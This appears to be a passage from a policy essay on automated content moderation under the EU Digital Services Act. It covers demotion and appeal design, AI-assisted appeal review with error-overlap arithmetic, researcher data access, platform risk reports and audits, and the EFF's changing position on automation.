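Demoting a doubtful post until a person reviews it preserves more of an innocent author's audience than removing it. But the demotion is temporary only if someone reviews the post. With 10,000 reviews a day for 547,500 borderline posts, fewer than one in 50 would get a review on the day the software flagged it. The platform could let the demotion lapse after, say, 48 hours without a review. Some harmful posts would regain their reach, but the platform could no longer use "temporary" demotion as a permanent penalty. It should also tell authors when it demotes their posts, because most won't notice otherwise.

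A platform could also restore a removed post as soon as its author appeals, and take it down again only if the appeal fails. In the invented example, this would immediately restore 2,400 innocent posts along with 7,600 violating ones. That would be reckless for threats or intimate images, but it might be acceptable for some low-risk rules. Removals for adult nudity are better candidates than removals for hateful conduct, because Facebook reverses a much larger share of them when users appeal.

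Appeals would succeed less often once people learned that appealing automatically restored a post. Keller warned that spammers and trolls file groundless appeals to impose costs on platforms, and automatic restoration would give them another reason to do so. A platform could limit this abuse by denying automatic restoration to users whose recent appeals had failed.

### Correcting every similar case

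When one user wins an appeal, the platform could look for other removals with the same cause. Suppose a mistaken entry on its list of known files has led to 1,000 removals, and 30 of the authors appeal. If a reviewer finds the mistake in the first appeal, the platform can delete the entry, cancel the strikes and restore all 1,000 posts, including the 970 whose authors never appealed. To do this, the platform has to record which entry or model version caused each removal.

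Automatic restoration works less well if the file was correctly listed and the user won because of context. A news programme may have good reason to show part of an extremist video, but restoring every copy would also bring back those that supporters posted. Reviewers could first check a sample of the copies, and the platform could restore the rest automatically only if nearly all of the sample broke no rules. Without this check, one mistaken reversal would affect every copy, just as a mistaken removal does.

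Verfassungsblog also proposes that reviewers correct the training examples that led a classifier to close an account wrongly. Individual appeals would then help repair the system, which supports Klonick's objection to treating appeals and system repair as alternatives. Reviewers would need to record why they reversed a decision, because a "restore" button doesn't capture the reason.

### AI-assisted appeals

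The main argument for letting AI help with appeals is speed. If a post's views have a half-life of two hours, restoring it in five minutes helps its author much more than restoring it in a day. A language model can also read every explanation and attachment that users submit, including at night and in languages for which the platform has few reviewers.

Verfassungsblog argues that the DSA allows alternatives to case-by-case review. The law's preamble says that complaint "systems", rather than individual complaints, should be subject to human review. But Article 20 requires staff to supervise "decisions", so the argument is open to doubt. York and McSherry want people to decide appeals.

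A second system for reviewing appeals is useful only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose each of two models misjudges 10% of a set of expert-labelled posts. If their errors are independent, both misjudge about 1% of the posts, so the second repeats one in ten of the first one's mistakes. If both misjudge about 7%, the second repeats seven in ten and would reject most of the appeals it ought to grant.

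A platform can run this test before it lets a model handle appeals. To keep the overlap small, it should train the second model on different labels, hide the first model's score from it and give it the user's explanation. Using a model from another company may not be enough if both were trained on the same moderators' decisions.

One compromise would let AI restore posts but leave every refusal to a person. Suppose 2,400 of 10,000 appeals are justified, and a model grants 2,000 of those along with 300 unjustified ones. Reviewers still have 7,700 appeals to read, so the platform saves less than a quarter of the work, but most of the wronged authors get their posts back within minutes. Anyone who had reported one of the 300 violating posts would need a way to challenge its return.

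### What outsiders can see

Researchers who request platform data under Article 40 of the DSA must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests and study systemic risks in the EU. If they had the original posts, they could check whether individual decisions were right. Keller suggested that expert groups with information about removals could also challenge them, which would help authors who don't appeal.

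In 2025, Tessa and colleagues reported that researchers found the request forms hard to locate and the eligibility rules too strict. Platforms answered slowly and vaguely, and documented their data poorly. Opening the records also carries a privacy risk, because removed posts can include intimate images or expose victims of harassment. Researchers can study the most sensitive material in secure facilities without taking copies, but this makes the work slower and more expensive.

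The public database doesn't contain the posts, and companies often leave optional fields empty, including the link to the rule they applied. The European Commission met the largest platforms and national regulators on 2 December 2026 to discuss the database and the transparency reports, according to its *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

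### What audits and risk assessments have achieved

The largest platforms write their own annual risk assessments under the DSA and hire outside firms to audit their compliance. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found some signs of change in the latest reports, though not all had been published. Most companies now compare their protection of children with guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025. Snapchat added risks concerning users under 13 and the recruitment of children into crime.

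Auditors sometimes contradict the companies that hire them. Pornhub again refused to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that it would threaten adults' privacy and push people to less safe alternatives. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected this argument and rated the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. The audit made the failure public, but the company had not changed its policy.

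Companies also decide how to describe their own risks. X, which is under investigation over sexual images generated by its chatbot Grok, mostly described synthetic intimate imagery as something people make elsewhere. TikTok said it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, about 70% of them automatically. It was unclear whether these were all the synthetic videos on the platform, so the total is little help in estimating how many the labelling missed.

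Scott and Jahangir note that the reports don't address whether companies are keeping users safe. The findings they describe also don't show how often software removes lawful posts. A Commission investigation led Meta to promise a text box and attachments for its appeal forms. Audits may help regulators decide what to investigate, but so far the threat of enforcement has produced the clearer improvement in appeals.

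### From temporary automation to permanent conditions

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) has changed its position as automation has spread. In April 2020, York and McSherry urged platforms to commit publicly to restoring and expanding human review as soon as the pandemic eased. Until then, they wanted platforms to follow the Santa Clara Principles, a civil society standard that calls for published removal figures, clear notice and a robust appeals process. Before a revised version appeared in 2021, EFF noted that most major platforms had endorsed the principles in 2019 but only Reddit had implemented them in full.

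By July 2026, York and McSherry had moved from asking whether companies should use AI to moderate to asking under what conditions. They still call for transparency and appeals, and specify that users must be able to supply context and that human moderators should decide promptly. They also recommend that companies regularly audit their systems for bias, especially in conflict zones and in languages with little training data, hold outside vendors to the same standards, and publish assessments of how their moderation affects human rights.

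Two further recommendations are that lawmakers should not effectively require automated moderation, and should not dictate platforms' design choices to favour or disfavour particular expression. Very short deadlines for judging users' complaints conflict with the first recommendation, because a platform without reviewers on duty can meet such deadlines only by using software.

York and McSherry also say that automation should help human moderators, not replace them. On large platforms, it has already replaced them for most decisions. The 2021 version of the Santa Clara Principles, which York and McSherry draw on, is less strict and accepts automated removals and suspensions, with or without human review, if there is "sufficiently high confidence" in the quality and accuracy of the process. The passage they quote includes no threshold for that confidence. A platform could define one by publishing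 an error budget for each language and rule, and by switching off automatic removal wherever an independent audit found the budget exceeded.
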